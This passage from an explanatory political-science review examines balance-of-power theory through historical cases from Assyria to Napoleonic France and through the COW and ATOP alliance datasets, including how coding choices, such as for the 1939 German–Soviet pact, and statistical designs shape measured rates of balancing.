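The objection about islands is harder to settle with historical evidence. Britain had a strong navy, a small army, a wealthy trading economy and water between itself and its rivals. Any of these could explain why continental governments feared it less than they feared France. Levy and Thompson had partly anticipated the problem, writing that the larger contrast was between a power that dominates land and people and one that dominates markets. That contrast broadens the category but does not show which of these traits matters. Of the three leading sea powers they name, only the Dutch Republic had land frontiers with stronger neighbours, and one case is too few to separate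 the effects of geography from those of naval strength.

Whether naval strength or geography protected Britain and the United States from coalitions matters for predictions about other states, such as China. China now has the world's largest navy by number of ships, along with a very large army and long land borders. If naval strength reassures other great powers, the growth of China's fleet should do little to unite them against it. But if Britain and the United States were protected by distance and water, China's neighbours have no such reason to feel reassured.

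The American case depends almost entirely on whether the scholar classifies the United States as a land power or a sea power. For a scholar who treats it as a land power and measures capabilities by military spending in the mid-2000s, it would be well above the one-third threshold, and the lack of a coalition against it would be the most serious exception to the 2005 finding. The 2010 article predicts no such coalition if the United States is a sea power. A scholar who measured land power by the number of soldiers could reach a third result, because China had more.

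In their original article, Levy and Thompson answer part of this objection by emphasising what leading powers seek. They argue that sea powers have added air and space forces to their fleets since the twentieth century but still use them mainly to control the routes that everyone depends on. They also limit the claim to relations with other great powers and the more developed regions. The United States occupied Iraq in 2003 and replaced its government, the kind of threat they associate with land powers, but it did not do this to China or France.

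Counting only the alliances of recognised great powers also leaves out many of the people who had most to fear from a leading sea power. The British East India Company conquered much of India with an army recruited largely there, and in 1780 the Marathas, Mysore and Hyderabad, three of the strongest Indian states, formed a coalition against it. This coalition supports Levy and Thompson's reasoning, since its members were responding to an army on their borders, but it also shows that their result describes only how great powers treated Britain.

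### Two thousand years of other systems

Levy and Thompson came to doubt that their results would hold outside the European and global systems of the last five centuries. In *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), they argued that these systems had a distinctive set of arrangements that probably does not generalise to others.

A group of political scientists and historians examined some of those other systems in *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth 2007). The book's eight case studies cover Assyria and its neighbours, the Greeks and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas before and during European conquest, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. The group published a shorter version of the argument as *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues 2007). They complain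 that nearly everything scholars think they know about the balance of power comes from modern Europe and the world of the twentieth and early twenty-first centuries. In their view, European evidence can count against the theory but cannot show that it applies elsewhere, because the theory was developed to explain Europe.

Kaufman and colleagues mainly test whether outcomes match balance-of-power theory. If the theory is right, power should normally be divided among two or more leading states, and a system dominated by one state should be unstable. They define hegemony as one state's effective control over another's foreign policy, so they can ask how much of a system one state controls. They class a system as mainly hierarchical when a single state dominates most of it militarily and politically. Under this rule, Rome dominated its system even though the Parthian empire remained outside its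 control.

They report that in their cases the outcome was hegemony "over and over again". A strict reader could reject the theory on that result alone, but they also asked whether states had at least tried to prevent hegemony. The theory might be right about how states respond to a potential hegemon but wrong about whether that response works.

They use a stricter rule than Walt's, counting a state as balancing only if it acts to check a power that might dominate the whole system. If it allies with that power against a local rival, they count it as bandwagoning, however frightening the rival. In 201 BCE Rhodes and Pergamum asked Rome for help against Philip V of Macedon, who was attacking their region. Walt's definition would count this as balancing against the more immediate threat, while the stricter rule would count it as bandwagoning if Rome was already a potential hegemon. Rome abolished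 the Macedonian monarchy in 168 BCE and dominated the eastern Mediterranean soon afterwards, but Rhodes and Pergamum could not have been sure of this when they asked for help.

The editors give this uncertainty as one reason why balancing fails. Several states may want to dominate a system, and a coalition against one of them can clear the way for another. In 284 BCE Qin joined Yan, Zhao, Han and Wei in defeating Qi, the main obstacle to Qin's ambitions in the east. By 221 BCE Qin had conquered all five states.

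Even states that recognise the danger may pass the buck, and the conqueror can encourage this by offering one state a separate peace or bribing officials in another. Kaufman and colleagues take this point from Victoria Hui, who wrote the chapter on China. Strengthening a state at home is also difficult, because the necessary reforms take money or privileges from people powerful enough to resist.

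Conquest also makes later conquest easier when the conqueror can govern and tax what it has taken. In an agricultural society, land provides soldiers and revenue, and better administration lets a ruler hold more of it. A coalition can match such a state's resources for a time and then break up, while the conqueror keeps its gains.

Europe may have avoided this result partly because it happened to have strong states around it. Kaufman and colleagues cite the historian Ludwig Dehio, who argued that new powers from the edges of the system, above all Russia and the United States, repeatedly entered it and restored the balance. A system with no strong states beyond its borders lacks this protection. If Dehio is right, Europe's long record of failed bids for hegemony reflects the help of these outsiders as well as the willingness of its own states to resist.

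### Outcomes and attempts

The same history can support balance-of-power theory or count against it, depending on whether a scholar records what states tried to do or who ended up in control.

| Would-be dominant power | Resistance | Did resistance prevent domination? |
|---|---|---|
| Assyria | A coalition including Damascus, Hamath and Israel fought it at Qarqar in 853 BCE | For over a century, until Assyria took Damascus in 732 BCE |
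| Persia in Greece | Thirty-one Greek communities appear on the monument to the victory of 480–479 BCE, while many others stayed out or helped Persia | Yes |
| Qin in China | Coalitions formed repeatedly between 318 and 241 BCE, and one forced Qin to give up land in 296 | No, Qin conquered its last rival in 221 BCE |
| Napoleonic France | Great powers fought it repeatedly, with long intervals of peace or alliance | Yes |

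Only a small minority of Greece's several hundred city-states fought Persia. Thebes and much of Thessaly took Persia's side, and Argos stayed neutral. A scholar who counts each state's decision would therefore find little balancing, while one who records only whether Persia conquered Greece would count the case as a success for the theory. The resistance succeeded because the minority included Athens, which provided about half of the allied fleet at Salamis, and Sparta, which led the army. A count that gives every state equal weight omits these differences in military importance.

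China gives the opposite result. Two scholars could disagree about whether states balanced successfully against Qin without either making a factual mistake. One who counted coalitions would find states resisting Qin for generations, but one who looked only at the outcome in 221 BCE, when Qin had conquered its rivals, would conclude that balancing had failed.

The unit of analysis can widen the gap further. Kaufman and colleagues supplement their case studies with a larger dataset that records how many decades different systems spent with one, two or more leading powers. In a hypothetical system, coalitions defeat four bids for hegemony over 400 years, then a fifth bid succeeds and creates an empire that lasts 600 years. Coalitions have defeated 80% of the bids, but the system has been free of domination for only 40% of its decades, because the one failure of balancing accounts for 60 decades.

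The findings also depend heavily on when a study ends. The book's chapter on India ends in 232 BCE, around the emperor Ashoka's death, when the Maurya empire dominated most of the subcontinent. By about 185 BCE the empire had collapsed and several states again shared the region, so a study that ended a century later would have found a more divided system.

Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni disputed the group's verdict in *The End of Balance-of-Power Theory?* (2009), published in the same journal as the group's article. The theory is easier to defend as a claim about what states do than as a claim that no state will ever dominate the rest. Scholars who defend it this way need to specify how strongly states should resist a leading power, and when. Every empire eventually falls, so a defender who sets no time limit will always find a restored balance. Waltz is open to this objection when he writes,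 in a passage that Kaufman and colleagues quote, that hegemony has led to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate".

Outcomes are still the more direct evidence about Waltz's theory, which concerns whether balances form. They are poor evidence about Walt's theory, because threatened states may resist and lose. No state achieved lasting domination in Europe, but that does not establish that balancing prevented it. Kaufman and colleagues note that most scholars accept that power in Europe was roughly balanced but question whether alliances, rearmament and the copying of successful rivals produced the result. To show that they did, a historian would need evidence that a would-be hegemon failed because other states resisted it and would probably have succeeded if they had not.

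## What the alliance datasets record

Treaties are the easiest evidence of resistance to collect because they have dates, signatories and texts. The Correlates of War project (COW) published its first list of alliances in 1966, and the Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions project (ATOP) published its own in 2002. Most statistical work on alliances uses one or the other.

The coders of both datasets recorded what governments promised each other. Neither dataset has a column for balancing or bandwagoning, so a researcher who wants to count balancing has to decide separately which state was the most powerful or threatening, whether a treaty opposed that state, and often why each government signed.

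### Correlates of War

COW's founders wanted to know whether the pattern of alliances in one year helps to predict wars in the following years. For this purpose, Small and Singer (1969), in *Formal Alliances, 1816-1965*, included only treaties between members of the interstate system. Until 1919, a member needed a population of at least 500,000 and diplomatic recognition from Britain and France. After that, a state qualified by joining the League of Nations or the United Nations, or by having at least 500,000 people and recognition from any two major powers.

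The coders sorted the treaties into three classes. In a defence pact (class I), the signatories promise to fight for one another if a third state attacks. In a neutrality or non-aggression pact (class II), they promise to stay out of a partner's war or not to attack each other. In an entente (class III), they promise only to consult or cooperate in a crisis. The coders read each text literally and turned to diplomatic historians when the wording was ambiguous. The class therefore does not measure whether the governments liked each other or expected to keep their word.

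Some of the exclusions matter greatly for a study of balancing. Small and Singer left out one-sided guarantees, such as the 1951 treaty in which the United States agreed to defend Japan, because they wanted commitments that bound at least two states. They also left out agreements that covered only bases, aid and training, such as the American agreement with Spain. Finally, they left out alliances that states made during a war or in the three months before entering one, unless the alliance outlasted the war.

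The three-month rule makes sense in studies that predict war, since a pact that governments sign because war is imminent can hardly have caused it. But threatened states often find allies at the last moment, and the rule excludes those alliances. Britain, for example, signed its mutual-assistance treaty with Poland on 25 August 1939, nine days before it declared war on Germany.

Many treaties contain several promises, and early versions of the data recorded only the strongest. If two states with an entente later signed a defence pact, Small and Singer dropped the entente. They also dropped bilateral treaties once the same states joined a multilateral treaty of the same class, as when the Soviet Union's allies joined the Warsaw Pact. This suited their aim of measuring how committed states were to each other, but it makes the number of treaties in the data a poor guide to how often governments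 decided to ally.

Correlates of War's *Formal Alliances (v4.1)*, the latest version on the project's list of data releases, appeared in April 2013 and covers 1816 to 2012. It separates neutrality pacts (type IIa) from non-aggression pacts (type IIb). The strongest promise still determines an alliance's overall type, but the coders now also list what each member promised, so a user can tell when only one side agreed to fight.

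Version 4.1 contains 414 alliances. *Alliance Data*, the documentation for a copy of the data in the programming language R, breaks them down into 3,252 entries, each recording what one state promised another. The same treaty can therefore count for much more in one file than in the other. Small and Singer give the example of the Rio Pact, a defence treaty among 21 American states. It is one alliance but contains 420 commitments, because each member made a promise to each of the other 20.

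### ATOP

ATOP's coders recorded every promise in a treaty instead of placing the treaty in a class. *Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions, 1815-1944* (Leeds, Ritter and colleagues, 2002) introduced the dataset. The current version, 5.1, extends the coverage to 2018, and its authors last updated it in August 2022, according to the Quality of Government Institute (QoG), a Swedish research centre that redistributes the data.

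Under ATOP's definition, which QoG reproduces, independent states form an alliance when they formally agree to work together militarily in a conflict that has begun or might begin. A treaty qualifies if it contains at least one of five obligations:

- **Defence:** to give active military support if another state attacks the ally's territory or sovereignty.
- **Offence:** to give active military support even though nobody has attacked the ally.
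- **Neutrality:** not to help the ally's opponent in a conflict.
- **Non-aggression:** not to use force against the ally.
- **Consultation:** to communicate with the ally in a military crisis, with the aim of coordinating a response.

The coders apply these definitions strictly. According to QoG, a promise not to "take part in any coalition directed against the other party" is too vague to count as neutrality. The treaty must state that the signatory will remain neutral or will not help the opponent in any way.

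ATOP's separate columns record promises of defence, neutrality, non-aggression and consultation in Russia's 1992 treaty with Kyrgyzstan. Under COW's original rules, the treaty would be a class I alliance, a label that records only the promise of defence.

The full ATOP dataset also records conditions on a promise, including whether it applies only against a particular opponent or in a particular war, and whether any of the treaty is secret. *Alliances and War* (Williams 2026), a chapter of an online textbook, describes how Jesse Johnson and Brett Ashley Leeds used these details in 2011 to test whether defensive alliances deter attack. They excluded secret alliances, promises that did not cover the state under attack, and promises that did not apply to the potential attacker. If an alliance covered only an ongoing war, they counted it only against states on the opposing side.

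A study of balancing needs only some of the same filters. A secret treaty cannot deter an enemy that doesn't know about it, so Johnson and Leeds were right to exclude such treaties. But governments can balance in secret. France and Russia kept the terms of their 1893–94 alliance secret, yet it is one of the clearest cases of balancing in the data because the text named Germany as the opponent. A researcher who counted only treaties with a named opponent would include the Franco-Russian alliance but miss NATO, whose founding treaty names none.

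Many users never see these details because they work with simplified files. *Alliance Networks*, a data page at the University of California, Davis, offers a file of "defense pacts" that counts a promise of either defence or offence as a pact. Prussia and Italy agreed in April 1866 to fight Austria together so that Prussia could dominate Germany and Italy could take Venetia. A file built this way does not distinguish their alliance from a promise to protect a victim of attack.

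### The two lists compared

| | COW | ATOP |
|---|---|---|
| Current version and years covered | 4.1, 1816–2012 | 5.1, 1815–2018 |
| How promises are stored | An overall type for the alliance, with each member's terms listed separately | A yes or no for each of five obligations |
| Separate category for offence | No | Yes |
| Yearly entries for one state's promises to another | 120,784 | 272,046 (version 5.0) |

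The totals in the last row come from the documentation for peacesciencer's *Correlates of War directed dyad-year alliance data* and for *Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions (ATOP) Project Data (v. 5.0)*. ATOP's total is more than twice COW's, although it covers only seven more years. Large treaties explain some of the difference, because the number of entries grows roughly with the square of the membership. For example, ATOP includes the 1975 Helsinki Accords as a non-aggression agreement, and a treaty like this, with 35 signatories, can add up to 1,190 entries a year.

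The lists also differ for the years before the Second World War. Small and Singer report four class II treaties for 1816–99, or 11% of the alliances in those years, and 37 for 1900–39, or 48%. These figures imply a total of about 113 alliances. ATOP's first release listed 212 for 1815–1944. The gap cannot be attributed to any single rule, because ATOP's period is longer and includes the Second World War, when governments made many alliances that COW excluded.

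Both lists mix pacts against common enemies with other kinds of treaties. Steven Miller (2026), in *Some Comments on (Weighting) Alliance Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity*, calculates that 86% of the alliances in ATOP 5.1 have only two members. About 35% include a promise of defence, 16% a promise of neutrality, just over 10% a promise of offence, 56% a promise of non-aggression and 49% a promise to consult. These percentages add up to more than 100 because many treaties contain several promises.

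The mix of promises in alliances has changed a great deal over time. In ATOP's data for 1815–1944, 49% of alliances promised defence and 24% promised non-aggression. Miller thinks a non-aggression promise from Russia no longer means what it did 150 years ago. Russia has joined 157 alliances since 1815, nearly as many as France (91) and Britain (69) combined, and the recent ones include non-aggression agreements with Belize and Dominica. A researcher who counts every ATOP alliance equally will conclude that states ally far more often than they used to, even though much of the increase comes from treaties that have little to do with any threat.

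Non-aggression pacts cause the most trouble for a count of balancing, because states often sign them with neighbours they fear. Poland signed one with the Soviet Union in 1932 and made a similar declaration with Germany in 1934, while also allied with France. If all three agreements count as alliances, Poland was allied with both states that invaded it in 1939. Counting the Helsinki Accords would likewise make the United States and the Soviet Union allies after 1975. Counting only promises to fight avoids these results, but leaves out the evidence that Germany used non-aggression pacts to keep its neighbours from combining against it.

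### Coding the German–Soviet pact of 1939

Germany and the Soviet Union signed their non-aggression treaty in Moscow on 23 August 1939, with a secret protocol that divided much of eastern Europe between them. Applying the published rules literally gives this result:

| Provision | ATOP | COW version 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 1: neither will attack the other | Non-aggression | Non-aggression |
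| Article 2: neither will support a third power at war with the other | Neutrality | Neutrality |
| Article 3: they will stay in contact on questions of common interest | Probably not consultation, since the article does not mention a crisis | Probably not an entente, for the same reason |
| Article 4: neither will join a group of powers aimed at the other | Too vague to count as neutrality | Adds nothing to the treaty's type |
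| Secret protocol: each side has a "sphere of influence" | Not offence, since neither side promises to fight; the secrecy is noted | No type covers it |

COW's original scheme puts the Nazi-Soviet pact in class II. But a literal reading of the three-month rule excludes it, because Germany invaded Poland nine days later and the pact did not outlast the war. COW's current data host, Douglas Gibler, publishes a list of the cases he considered and excluded, so researchers can check how he applied rules like this one.

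The secret protocol to the 1939 Nazi-Soviet pact is the most important evidence on whether the Soviet Union was bandwagoning, but it barely affects the coding. The published articles look like an agreement to stay out of each other's wars. The protocol assigned eastern Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Finland to the Soviet sphere, and Soviet troops entered Poland on 17 September. For a scholar who follows Schweller and counts joining for gain as bandwagoning, this is much better evidence than the treaty's text. The protocol became public only later in the 1940s, from captured German documents, and the Soviet government denied its existence until 1989.

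The same entry could therefore appear in a study in several ways:

| Rule the researcher adopts | How the Soviet Union is counted |
|---|---|
| Any new alliance by a threatened state is balancing | Balancing |
| Any alliance with the most threatening state is bandwagoning | Bandwagoning |
| Only promises to fight count as taking sides | Neither |
| Neutrality promises count as staying out | Hiding |

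The balancing result is the worst of the four. Many researchers might find the rule that would produce it reasonable, since threatened states often look for allies, but here the ally was the source of the threat. A researcher can prevent this error by checking whether the new ally is itself the threat.

Choosing between the other three is harder. Schweller himself thought the pact could be seen as appeasement or buck-passing. I think bandwagoning fits best once we take the protocol into account, because the Soviet Union gained land it could not safely have taken against German opposition. But someone with only the dataset would have good reason to choose hiding.

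The datasets also do not record which state joined the other. In a file organised by state and year, the German-Soviet pact becomes six entries, because both states made promises in 1939, 1940 and 1941. The entries for the two states are identical. A researcher who considers Germany the main threat will examine the Soviet Union's behaviour, and vice versa.

### What a list of treaties leaves out

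Even a perfect list of treaties would give a distorted count of balancing, because states also respond to danger in other ways. Whether the count is too high or too low depends on which responses the list leaves out.

| Missing from the list | Example | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment without a treaty | Russia's support for Serbia in 1914 | Lowers balancing or bandwagoning, depending on the side chosen |
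| Rearmament | Britain's in the mid-1930s | Lowers balancing |
| Neutrality without a treaty | Spain's refusal to enter the war in 1940 | Lowers hiding, and so raises the shares of balancing and bandwagoning |
| Alliances that governments discussed but never signed | British and French talks with the Soviet Union in 1939 | Lowers attempts to balance, but also conceals refusals to balance |
| One-sided guarantees (in COW's original rules) | Britain's guarantee to Poland in March 1939 | Lowers balancing |

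Informal alignment is the hardest omission to correct. A researcher who repeated Walt's Middle Eastern survey using only formal treaties would leave out the partnership between the United States and Israel, and so would test his theory on a different set of cases. Miller makes a similar complaint that the data include a defence promise between Russia and Armenia but none between Russia and China.

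A list of signed treaties omits failed negotiations, which scholars could count in different ways. In the summer of 1939, British and French officials negotiated with the Soviet government over an alliance against Germany. The talks collapsed in August, partly because Poland would not let Soviet troops cross its territory. A scholar studying what states tried to do could count three governments that explored balancing, while one studying what they chose could count the failure as evidence that states do not readily balance. Small and Singer also exclude signed treaties that never came into force, such as the European Defence Community treaty, which the French parliament rejected in 1954.

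A researcher can recover some of the missing cases by starting from a list of states instead of a list of treaties. Every state then appears in every year, and those without an alliance score zero. This gives the count a complete denominator, but the zeros cover different kinds of conduct. A state that doubled its army, one that waited for its neighbour to fight, and one that faced no danger might all score zero in the same year. To separate them, the researcher needs other data, such as military spending, and a measure of threat that does not depend on what the state did next.

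The written text can also overstate how far a government has committed itself. Poast and Dancy (2026), in a handbook chapter on alliance treaties, argue that vague wording lets states keep their freedom of action in a crisis. Italy had been allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary since 1882, but it stayed neutral in 1914 on the grounds that its allies had not been attacked, and it joined their enemies the following year. The datasets record Italy's promise correctly, but anyone who used it to predict which side Italy would take in the war would have been wrong.

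### How much the choice of data matters

Accounting for the terms of treaties can change a result greatly. Earlier research had suggested that allies joined each other in war only about 25% of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, checked what each ally had promised and in which circumstances, and found that states kept their promises about 75% of the time. The figures differ because many treaties do not require members to fight in every war. An ally that had promised only to consult, or to fight only against a particular enemy, could stay out of a war without breaking its word.

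If governments usually ignored their treaties, signing one would be weak evidence of balancing. The higher estimate of how often they kept them gives researchers more reason to take defence pacts seriously, at least for the period it covers, 1816 to 1944. But a state that kept its promise was not necessarily balancing. Austria-Hungary fought beside Germany in the First World War, and whether that counts as balancing depends on whether the coder thinks Austria-Hungary feared Russia or was trying to expand in the Balkans.

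The period covered can also matter. Gibler (1998), in *An extension of the correlates of war formal alliance data set, 1648--1815*, extended the COW list back to the Peace of Westphalia and repeated earlier work on whether alliances lead to war. With the longer record, Gibler found that nineteenth-century alliances were no less likely to be followed by war than those of other centuries. Scholars had previously thought the nineteenth century unusual because its alliances seldom preceded wars.

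When Leeds and colleagues introduced ATOP in 2002, they repeated Brian Lai and Dan Reiter's 2000 study of alliance formation to show how the new data could affect existing conclusions. That study asked whether democracies, and states with similar political systems more generally, are especially likely to ally with each other. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether replacing COW with ATOP changes the measured rate of balancing. To learn that, a researcher would have to repeat a study that identifies the threatening power.

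### Giving powerful states more weight

Researchers also use alliance data to estimate how similar two states' foreign policies are, on the assumption that states with the same allies have similar interests. Miller shows how far the answer can depend on weighting, using Germany and Russia in 1914. The example comes from a 1999 article by Curtis Signorino and Jeffrey Ritter, who proposed a measure called *S*. It compares the two states' commitments to every state in Europe, including themselves, scored as 3 for a defence pact, 2 for neutrality or non-aggression, 1 for an entente and 0 for no alliance. Each state scores 3 towards itself. The formula is:

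*S* = 1 − 2 × (weighted sum of the differences) ÷ (3 × sum of the weights)

An *S* of 1 means the two states have identical commitments, and −1 means they are as different as possible. If all 20 European states have equal weight, the differences between the German and Russian scores add up to 18 out of a possible 60. *S* is then 1 − (2 × 18)/60, or 0.4, so Germany and Russia appear moderately similar just before they went to war with each other.

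Germany and Russia look similar mainly because neither had an alliance with 13 of the 20 states, including Portugal, Norway and Albania, and *S* counts each shared absence of an alliance as agreement. Those 13 states together held only 12% of Europe's military and industrial capabilities. Weighting each state by its share of those capabilities lowers *S* to −0.46, so Germany and Russia appear to be opponents even though the treaties are the same.

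The weighted result is more plausible for 1914, but Miller warns against using the same method for later periods. The usual measure of capabilities averages a state's shares of world population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, military spending and military personnel. Population makes up a third of the measure, so populous states receive a great deal of weight. Miller observes that, with these weights, the similarity between Israel and Jordan in 1950 would depend much more on their relations with India than with Egypt. He prefers measures that correct for the agreement expected by chance. He also advises against treating the classes of treaty as a scale, since a non-aggression promise is not obviously a stronger commitment than a promise to consult.

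The treaties scored for 1914 also do not fully match the sides states took in the war. The table lists Austria-Hungary, Italy and Romania as Germany's allies, but Italy and Romania later fought against it. The Ottoman Empire scores zero for Germany but entered the war on its side. Serbia scores zero for Russia, which mobilised in its support that July.

### Defence cooperation agreements

Brandon Kinne's dataset of defence cooperation agreements, introduced in 2020, records some cooperation that alliance lists miss. Each agreement is between two states and covers everyday military matters such as joint exercises, research, training and arms sales, without obliging either to defend the other. Williams reports that governments have made more than 2,000 of these agreements since 1980. New alliances are much rarer, and some alliances last for decades with little change, so the agreements give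 researchers a better chance of seeing when two states moved closer together. COW now hosts the dataset alongside its own.

Data on defence agreements only partly solve the problem for a count of balancing. They begin in 1980, so they don't cover the wars against Napoleon or Hitler, and they still leave out rearmament and neutrality. The agreements also contain even less information about opponents than alliance treaties do. India has defence agreements with both the United States and Russia, and a researcher who treated each one as taking sides would count India as both balancing against and bandwagoning with the same power.

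## Statistical tests built on treaty data

To test for balancing statistically, researchers combine a list of treaties with estimates of how powerful or threatening each state was. They then ask whether danger makes states more likely to ally, and which side they join. These tests cover far more cases than Walt or Schroeder could study one by one, but their results still depend on the same choices of definition and denominator.

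### From a list of treaties to a test

The researcher first decides what each row of data represents. In a single-state design, it is one state in one year, such as France in 1893. In a pair design, which political scientists call dyadic, it is two states in one year. A directed version has two rows for each pair, one with Germany as the possible attacker of France and one with the roles reversed. Pairs let the researcher include distance and relative strength, but the number of rows grows quickly. A world of 200 states has 19,900 pairs every year, and most of them, such as Bolivia and Chad, could hardly fight each other. Many researchers therefore keep only neighbours and pairs that include a major power, which usually raises the measured rate of alliance even though the states' behaviour is the same.

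The next step is to measure power and threat. Johnson, in *External Threat and Alliance Formation* (2017), measures the threat to a state by the chance that a challenger would defeat it. Campbell (2019), in *Alliances and Conflict, or Conflict and Alliances?*, adopts the same approach, using the Correlates of War capabilities index:

*p* = challenger's capabilities ÷ (challenger's capabilities + target's capabilities)

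In the figures for 1914 that Signorino and Ritter used, Germany had 25% of Europe's capabilities, Russia 21%, Britain 20%, France and Austria-Hungary 8% each, and Italy 5%. Germany's chance of defeating France alone is then 25 ÷ 33, or 0.76. If Russia fights beside France, the chance falls to 25 ÷ 54, or 0.46.

The same figures can show which side was stronger. When Britain entered the war in August 1914, France and Russia had 29% of Europe's capabilities, and Germany and Austria-Hungary had 33%. Britain joined the weaker side, which is balancing by Waltz's definition. When Italy entered in 1915, the Allies had 49% and the Central Powers, now including the Ottoman Empire, had 35%, so Italy was bandwagoning by the same definition. Schweller would probably also call this bandwagoning, because the Allies had promised Italy Austrian territory.

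The last step is to estimate how the chance of an alliance changes with threat, holding distance, type of government and other influences constant. Johnson and Campbell's outcome is whether the threatened state had a defence commitment that applied against that challenger. France therefore scores 1 against Germany in every year of its Russian alliance, whereas a study of new alliances would count only the year of signature. A state that joined the challenger can score 0, just like one that stayed out. This design can therefore show that threatened states are more likely to have allies, but not whether balancing is more common than bandwagoning.

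Threat can also have a strong effect on balancing even when balancing is rare. Suppose that 1% of unthreatened states and 3% of threatened states sign a new defence pact in a given year. Threat has tripled the rate, yet 97% of threatened states signed no new pact that year. If the 3% chance stayed constant for twenty years, about 46% of them would sign at least one. A scholar could describe the same behaviour as a threefold effect, a 3% annual rate or a 46% rate over twenty years.

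### Measuring shared interests

States may also ally because they want the same things. *Jumping on the Bandwagon* (Sweeney and Fritz 2004) explains great powers' alliances this way, including those of powers that join the stronger side. To test this explanation, researchers need a measure of interests, usually a similarity score such as Signorino and Ritter's *S*.

The scores can differ widely even when the treaties are the same. For Germany and Russia in 1914, *S* was 0.4 with equal weights and −0.46 with weights for capabilities. An older measure, Kendall's tau-b, compares how the two countries ranked each pair of European states by the strength of their commitments to them. Germany and Russia ranked 13 of the 190 pairs in the same order and 11 in opposite orders. For the other 166, at least one of them had equal commitments to both states. After an adjustment for these ties, tau-b is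 0.03, so the two countries' alliances look almost unrelated.

Frank Häge's corrections adjust for the agreement expected by chance. If we count only whether an alliance of any kind exists, and treat each state as its own ally, Germany and Russia each had four allies among the 20 states and matched on 14 of the 20, or 70%. But two states that each had four allies chosen at random would match on 68% on average. The corrected score is therefore (0.70 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.06. That is more sensible than the uncorrected 0.4 for two countries about to fight, though it does not reveal their hostility.

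No correction can help if treaties are poor evidence of shared interests. Miller, in *Some Comments on (Weighting) Alliance Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity*, lists the 12 alliances Russia had between 1850 and 1899. Eight were with Austria-Hungary, Prussia or Germany, its neighbours and later its enemies. Russia, Austria-Hungary and Germany signed a joint agreement in 1873, only seven years after Prussia and Austria fought a war. In Miller's view, such a treaty may signal more disagreement than no treaty would.

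A test of why states ally also risks circularity if it infers their interests from their alliances. Two allies will score as having similar interests partly because they are allied, and the researcher may then report that similar interests led them to ally. Using the previous year's scores does not solve the problem, because most treaties last longer than a year. United Nations votes provide separate evidence of interests, but only since 1946, after the bids for European hegemony that balancing theories mainly try to explain.

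### Tests of great powers

In 2004 Fritz and Sweeney also published *The (de)Limitations of Balance of Power Theory*, on where that theory applies. Their interest-based account challenges Waltz's view that states free to choose will join the weaker side. It conflicts less with Levy and Thompson's results, which concern balancing against leading states above a threshold of strength. In years when no state is close to dominating the others, great powers have more room to choose partners for reasons other than balancing.

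*Dangerous balances, 1816–1989* (2002) comes closer to Waltz. It concludes that great powers heading for war with one another generally used alliances to restrain stronger third parties and to add weaker states' capabilities to their own. But adding weaker states' capabilities is not necessarily balancing, because a state planning an attack would want them too. Prussia's alliance with Italy in 1866, for example, added a weaker state's army for a war Prussia wanted.

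Much of the apparent disagreement may come from which great powers each study includes. A sample of states heading for war includes many with good reason to restrain a rival, so it should show more balancing than a study of great-power alliances in general. Schweller made a similar complaint about Walt's sample of threatened states. The two approaches would conflict more directly if a scholar found that governments facing a likely war usually joined the stronger side, using the same states and years.

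### Tests of external and internal threat

According to Campbell, Johnson studied states in general and found strong evidence that threatened states seek allies. Earlier researchers, including Lai and Reiter, had usually measured threat by counting two states' military disputes over the previous five or ten years. Johnson objected that this count misses crises that governments settle by bargaining before a dispute begins. A challenger strong enough to get what it wants by threats may have few disputes on record.

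Johnson's measure solves that problem but captures little about intentions. The United States is an overwhelming threat to Canada if judged by relative capabilities, yet the two have been allies for more than 80 years. Campbell says that measuring capabilities without intentions "reduces threat to teeth without intent to bite". Johnson's measure is therefore closer to Waltz's theory than to Walt's, although the article has "threat" in its title. Counting past disputes produces other errors. Britain and Iceland had several naval confrontations over fishing between 1958 and 1976, when both belonged to NATO, while a newly aggressive government may have no recent disputes.

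Four years later, Edry, Johnson and Leeds (2021), in *Threats at Home and Abroad*, wrote that existing research had difficulty finding a consistent relationship between external threat and alliance formation. They suggested that researchers had neglected domestic enemies, as Steven David had argued in his work on omnibalancing. They tested this on alliances formed between 1946 and 2009, separating treaties by what members promised:

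- External threats encouraged states to form defence pacts.
- Internal threats that made civil conflict more likely encouraged consultation pacts.
- The internal threats most likely to draw in other countries also encouraged neutrality and non-aggression pacts.

These results give a good reason not to treat all alliances as one response. A researcher who grouped every treaty since 1946 together would mix governments that feared foreign armies with those that feared rebels. If the measure of threat covered only foreign armies, many alliances would seem to have no cause, and the estimated effect of threat would probably be weaker. A researcher who counted only defence pacts would find a clearer response to foreign threats but would miss much of what governments did about rebels. The disagreement here comes from both the data and the measure of threat.

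### Alliances that remove the danger

An alliance may deter the enemy that prompted it, which makes its cause hard to see afterwards. Suppose a state clashes three times with a neighbour, signs a defence pact and then has thirty years of peace. A researcher who measures threat by recent disputes will code most of those years as having an alliance but no threat. With many such cases, threatened states could seem no more likely than others to have allies, even if every threatened state had balanced.

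Research on deterrence suggests that the problem is real. Rice University's *Allies' military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015) reports on a study covering 1816 to 2000, in which Leeds, Johnson and Ahra Wu concluded that strong allies help to deter challengers. But in a thesis on two-member defence alliances since the Second World War, Leppo found that deeper alliances were more likely to coincide with conflict or be followed by it. Leppo suggests that states may ally because they expect a conflict, or that a close ally may make them bolder.

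A simple remedy is to study only new alliances and measure threat before they are signed. This removes the thirty quiet years from the example above. This remedy does not help when a government foresees a danger and finds an ally before any dispute occurs, because the threat will then seem to follow the treaty.

Campbell instead estimates alliance and conflict together, for a possible challenger and a possible target in each year from 1816 to 2000. In simplified form, the two equations are:

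chance of an alliance = threat + infant mortality + other measured causes + *u*

chance of a dispute = alliance + threat + other measured causes + *v*

Here *u* and *v* stand for unmeasured causes, such as a challenger's intentions or an ally's reliability. An ordinary regression of disputes on alliances assumes that *u* and *v* are unrelated. Campbell lets them vary together, since an aggressive neighbour may make both an alliance and a dispute more likely. With this change, Campbell finds that alliances neither deter nor provoke attacks.

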